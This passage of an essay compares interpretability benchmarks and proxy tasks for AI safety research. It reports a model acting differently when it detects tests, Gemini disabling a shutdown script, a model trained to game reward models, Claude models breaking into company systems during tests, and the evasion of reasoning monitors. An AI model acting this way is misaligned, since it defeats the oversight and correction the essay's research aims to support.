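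InterpBench's creator was more hopeful and argued that researchers who use a network with a known answer only have to make the network realistic enough, instead of guarding against every possible mistake. Furman agreed that the approach was worth pursuing but did not think it would make interpretability benchmarks as trustworthy as ordinary ones.

Ordinary benchmarks can have bad answer keys too, as SWE-Bench Pro did. Engineers found its broken tasks by reading them, but nobody can identify the correct circuit in a language model just by inspecting the model. The Trojan test partly avoided this problem by planting a few associations in an otherwise ordinary network, but it could test only whether tools found them.

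MIB's results show how much the choice can matter. Mueller and colleagues scored the same methods on the name-completion task in two ways. One score measured whether a method found the known circuit in the specially trained network. The other measured whether the circuit it found in GPT-2 behaved like the whole model.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Behaviour in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
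|---|---|---|
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients (best version on the known circuit) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Replacing each connection in turn was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activity in connected parts without testing cause and effect, did fairly well on the known circuit but poorly on GPT-2.

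This casts doubt on the claim by Gupta and colleagues that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on advanced ones. A method that failed on the known circuit did best on GPT-2, which is at least a real language model. They also noticed that their networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because the networks had been trained until they passed every check. That could put some attribution methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on other networks.

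The GPT-2 scores have a different weakness, because they measure behaviour, and a circuit can score well by reproducing the model's answers without being the one the model normally uses. Attribution with integrated gradients did well on both tests. Because the tests are likely to be wrong in different ways, this is better evidence for the method than a high score on either one alone.

Gupta and colleagues suggest making the networks more realistic by training each to contain many circuits. Researchers have also begun to use the existing networks for a harder problem, which is working out what each part of a circuit does once a circuit-finding method has identified the parts that matter. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, built on InterpBench, for AI agents that try to explain a circuit's parts and how they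 work together. Researchers can compare each explanation with the algorithm they put in the network, whereas in an ordinary language model a wrong explanation might sound just as convincing as the right one.

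## One benchmark or several for interpretability

Interpretability researchers now have many benchmarks but no standard one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the consequences. Researchers often show a method on hand-picked examples, leave out its failures and don't compare it with a simpler method. They also judge competing methods by different measures: sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they reconstruct a model's activity, circuits by whether they reproduce its behaviour, and steering vectors (patterns that researchers add to the activity to push a model towards a topic or habit) by how much the behaviour changes. People use all three to steer models, but the published scores don't show which works best for that.

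### What one benchmark would fix

A common test would make such comparisons possible, as AxBench did when it gave SAEs and difference-in-means the same concepts to detect.

A single benchmark would also lead researchers in a small field to test their methods on the same tasks. Only four teams entered the main contest to find Casper's Trojans. If researchers split across ten benchmarks, most rankings will compare only two or three methods. Casper told Filan in 2023 that exploratory work on networks can be valuable, but that nobody knows whether a piece of it is until someone applies it. A benchmark gives some evidence of a method's value immediately, even if that evidence is muddled.

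The third argument for a single benchmark is that authors could no longer pick the test that makes their work look best. Suppose a researcher makes a change to an SAE that does nothing, then tries it on eight independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. There is a 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, chance that at least one shows an improvement, and the researcher can put that result in the abstract. With a single compulsory measure, the chance stays at 5%. But fixing all eight measures in advance and requiring everyone to publish every result would work nearly as well as having only one, because readers would see the seven failures beside the success.

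Concentrating a field's effort on one benchmark helps only if the benchmark rewards the right thing. ImageNet's faults did limited harm because its ranking of models mostly held on other photographs from the web. Rankings of interpretability methods have held up less well so far. The circuit-finding method that did best on GPT-2 did worse than random on the network with a known circuit. Researchers with only one of those tests would not have known that anything was wrong.

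### Different tools, different jobs

Casper's case for several benchmarks begins with the different jobs that interpretability tools do. Two of these are attribution and synthesis, which the Trojan test scored separately. Other tools edit what a model does or try to reverse-engineer the algorithm it runs. A tool can succeed at one of these jobs without succeeding at another. For example, someone might delete a fact from a model without learning how the model stores facts, and a correct description of an algorithm may offer no convenient way to change it.

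Reasonable measures can disagree even within one job. Barez and colleagues propose five things to check:

- whether a tool's importance scores match the real effects of changing the parts
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether it survives a new random seed or a rewording
- whether the parts it names really cause the behaviour
- whether people can use it

The question about causes already needs more than one number:

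necessity = 1 − (performance with the part disabled / performance of the whole model)

sufficiency = performance with everything else disabled / performance of the whole model

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has two parts, A and B, that can each do the whole job. If researchers disable A, B takes over and the model still gets 90 right, so A's necessity is 0. If they disable everything except A, the model also gets 90 right, so A's sufficiency is 1. Finding A might satisfy someone who is curious about how the model does it, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to find B as well.

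The right score depends on what the explanation is for, and the field has not agreed on that. Barez and colleagues sort interpretability into six research programmes with different aims: doing the most useful safety work available now, giving a complete account of how models compute, studying how abilities form during training, forecasting and preventing bad behaviour before training ends, teaching models to explain themselves, and automating the research. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to the opportunities interpretability is creating in linguistics and cognitive science, and wants the field to "diversify away from AI safety". A tool that flags dangerous requests could be a major success for one of these programmes but irrelevant to another.

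Despite this disagreement, every interpretability benchmark could share at least one rule, which is to test explanations on inputs unlike the ones that produced them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that any interpretability claim worth relying on should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the output masculine might stand for "doctor" or for "man", and both explanations fit that data perfectly. If the neuron stands for "doctor", the program is biased. Testing the program on sentences about women who are doctors, or men who aren't, would show which explanation is right.

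Separate benchmarks make sense for interpretability tools that do different jobs and never compete. But SAEs, probes and steering vectors do compete to detect or steer the same concepts, so they should be compared on the same tests. Otherwise, "different jobs" can become an excuse for developers to test their method only on a benchmark made for it.

### Separate tracks, or a scheduled review

One compromise is to publish several tests together, grouped into tracks by purpose, with no overall score. MIB does this with separate tracks for circuits and causal variables. Nobody then has to decide how to weight steering against circuit quality, and the ranking reversals seen in GLUE and HELM can't arise between tracks.

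Barez and colleagues go further, asking researchers to report all five of their checks alongside baselines such as single neurons and random patterns, and to discuss the failures. They concede that this may be too demanding for large studies, that tests with people are slow, and that nobody has a firm basis for saying what score counts as success. Researchers with limited resources will probably run the easier checks and skip the rest. A more modest rule would require anyone who enters a track to report every measure in it but let them ignore the other tracks. That would keep the list short enough for someone to check. Checking matters because a bad measure does more harm when it is compulsory, and Chanin found two of SAEBench's eight measures unreliable enough to drop.

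The other compromise is a small set of benchmarks that a committee reviews on fixed dates. About a year passed between SAEBench's release and Chanin's audit, so a yearly review seems about right. Fixed dates matter because people tend to discover a test's faults when they are scoring poorly on it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro was useful, but it came while OpenAI was well behind Anthropic on that test.

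Results are easier to compare across benchmark versions in interpretability than in coding, because interpretability methods mostly run on models that anyone can download. A reviewer can rerun the old methods on each new version. Reviews also suit researchers who want a complete account of how models work. Barez and colleagues describe Leo Gao's plan to start with loose metrics, because current methods fail strict ones, and tighten them as the methods improve.

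The committee's weak point is its authority. Unlike DARPA, it would have no research money to hand out, so it would have to persuade researchers to accept its tests, including some whose own methods do badly on them.

### DeepMind's experiments with SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and came to doubt the usual metrics, reconstruction and sparsity. The team had improved both, but it was unclear how useful the improvements were. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say what was gained by making an imperfect one slightly better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, admits to not having learned much in the first half of that year.

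The team then tried to use SAEs to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The standard tool for this task is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Training on labelled examples sets the weights.

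The SAE version worked the same way but used only a few SAE features instead of all the raw numbers. The team expected it to handle unfamiliar requests better, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. If each feature stood for a concept, a probe built from features should detect harmfulness itself rather than quirks of the training examples.

This was wrong. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

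One task is not enough to reject a method, and SAEs had no room to improve on an almost perfect baseline, though they could still have matched it. Nanda draws the fairly narrow conclusion that SAEs underperform when researchers already know the concept, as in MIB and AxBench, but are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody expected. Reconstruction scores could not have shown this difference.

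### Choosing a task for each project

In December 2025 the team announced that it was giving up on near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) recommend that each project choose its own proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet. A researcher starts with something that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from detecting that they are being tested. Since those models don't exist yet, the researcher picks a related task on current models and tries every method that might work, starting with those that take the least effort. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince the researcher that they were closer to the goal.

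One example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts like "you're in a test" with its activity on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference from its activity during the same tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate with real users. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers have worked on for years, did no better than this simple subtraction.

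Researchers sometimes don't need to look inside a model to explain its behavior. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems, learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. A benchmark open only to interpretability tools would have excluded this method.

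Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the programs that rate answers during training, even where those programs favoured poor answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Each team then received one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its root cause. Three of the four teams found the objective.

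The DeepMind team recommends this game and accepts planted faults when it needs a known answer. It generally doesn't consider models with planted faults good for exploration because it thinks that they, like toy models and GPT-2 Small, are too artificial for findings to carry over to advanced systems. That is a fair criticism of several interpretability benchmarks.

A proxy task becomes a benchmark once other researchers adopt it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used an automated version of the auditing game, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the paper's new tool did better than agents with the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

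The two approaches differ mainly in who picks the test. Nanda, Smith and colleagues let researchers explore for a couple of weeks and then find a proxy task that fits what they discovered. This is a sensible way to decide whether to continue a project, but it provides weak evidence for outsiders because it lets researchers choose their own test, which a common benchmark does not. Researchers could fix this by naming a further task before they run it, or by letting a rival team choose one.

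### When the proxy drifts

Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks as much as to benchmarks. The DeepMind team imagines a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such statements but miss a model that lied more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and to change the task when they find one.

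To notice when they are overfitting to a proxy task, researchers could keep a second proxy for the same goal, never use it during development, and check it occasionally. If the score on the first task keeps rising and the score on the second doesn't, they are probably fitting the quirks of the first. This applies the idea of a test set to tasks instead of examples, and it fails if both tasks share a flaw. Standing benchmarks also drift from their goals, but outsiders have years to find out how. A private proxy task may get no such scrutiny before the researchers using it move on.

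Scores on a safety benchmark can also come to track general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many language models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Some popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model, then present the result as progress on safety.

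Even within one subject, the choice of metric could affect how closely scores tracked capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, improved with capability because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy was much less closely related to capability.

Interpretability is vulnerable to this because language models now do much of the work. Suppose last year's agent solved 40% of a set of audits alone and 50% with an interpretability tool. This year's agent solves 70% alone and 72% with the tool. The headline score has gone up by 22 points, but the tool's contribution has fallen from ten points to two. Barez and colleagues' measure of whether explanations help people has the right form:

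explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Putting an agent in the person's place would separate the tool's progress from the agent's.

Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. This is worth doing, but a low correlation proves little, since random numbers would also correlate weakly with capability. A good safety measure also has to agree with another measure of safety, and many of the tests Desai and colleagues compared did not.

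### Does usefulness crowd out understanding?

A blog post from May 2026, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to the whole approach. It distinguishes between judging research by what it teaches about how a model works and judging it by how much it improves a chosen metric. Looking inside models takes extra resources, and researchers who do it then have to beat methods that need fewer. The post argues that, over time, the projects that survive are the ones that improved a metric, and people stop asking what those projects taught.

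The post's example is a tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, made of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns the original model's activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild. The researchers warn that the description may include things the activity doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. The post concludes that the tool may fail on both scoreboards.

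The tool doesn't explain a mechanism, but researchers can measure whether the thoughts it reports are invented. If it reports suspicions that the model didn't have, it will raise false alarms, and a decent test of monitoring would count them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies with independent methods for this reason.

Nanda, Smith and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that a proxy task can be a prediction, since anyone who claims to understand a behaviour should be able to say what the model will do in a new situation. They agree that some of the field should do basic science, but think too many researchers choose it because it is more fun. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, used objective tasks mostly as a final check and was wary of letting them steer the research.

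How much the complaint about simpler rivals matters depends on the goal. If the aim is to make today's models safer and a simple prompt does that best, the prompt should win. Potts notes that people found and fixed GPT-4o's extreme flattery of its users in 2025 without, as far as the public knows, using circuits or features. With money at stake, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and fund interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. A benchmark that compares methods only on today's models will undervalue this future use of interpretability.

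### Anthropic changes course

Some of the methods that need fewer resources may already be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan of fully explaining neural networks. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. The team had struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating the model's activity into text was going well.

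The change came partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025, reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown. That might not be enough for a newer model, so a finding that a simple method is sufficient needs to be rechecked with each generation of models.

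The team's new work is easier to score than its old work. A monitor can be scored on the share of misbehaviour it catches and how often it raises a false alarm, but these measures can mislead if misbehaviour is much more common in the benchmark than in real use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it is right about 95% of the time. In a million real conversations with 100 bad ones, it catches 90 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. A useful benchmark would need to report results at realistic rates of misbehaviour. It would also need planted cases of misbehaviour, because nobody can count the real ones that every method missed. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

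The team also investigates incidents, such as Claude models breaking into real companies' systems during tests. Each investigation has to explain a single event, so there is no leaderboard. Researchers can best test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen when they change the supposed cause and run the situation again.

In 2023 Casper argued for more engineering in interpretability because he thought the field needed a mix of engineering and basic research, and most interpretability work for AI safety then aimed at basic understanding. Two leading company teams have since moved towards engineering, so the same argument may now favour protecting basic research. Both teams also choose many of their own tests and run some of them on models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. The field therefore still needs public benchmarks on downloadable models, if only so that outsiders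 can compare the companies' methods.

### Which goals suit which answer

Detecting or steering a concept that researchers can already name is the best candidate for a single benchmark. Labelled examples provide the correct answers, researchers can test every kind of method on the same task, and the results so far mostly agree. AxBench is already close to such a benchmark, though it needs better labels and a fairer way to choose steering strength.

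Forecasting also suits a single benchmark, because researchers can record what they expect a model to do after training and then check their forecasts against the trained model. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a model's activity before finetuning predicted its alignment scores afterwards. A shared set of training runs would let rival forecasters compete on equal terms.

Monitoring needs one agreed scoring method and test cases that keep changing, because a model or its developer could learn to pass a fixed set.

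Reverse-engineering needs several benchmarks for now, because tests on networks with known circuits and tests on ordinary models have different weaknesses. If methods began to rank in the same order on more realistic networks with known circuits as they do on ordinary models, there would be less reason to keep both kinds of test, and the field could settle on one.

Discovery is the task least suited to a standing benchmark, because a hidden fault no longer tests it once someone publishes the fault. SAEs also seem most useful for discovery, so researchers who judged them only on fixed tests would probably drop them for the wrong reason. Organisers could instead run a series of auditing games with the same rules and a new hidden fault each time. The faults would vary in difficulty, so scores from different years would be hard to compare, but teams that played the same game could still learn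 which of their tools had found something.
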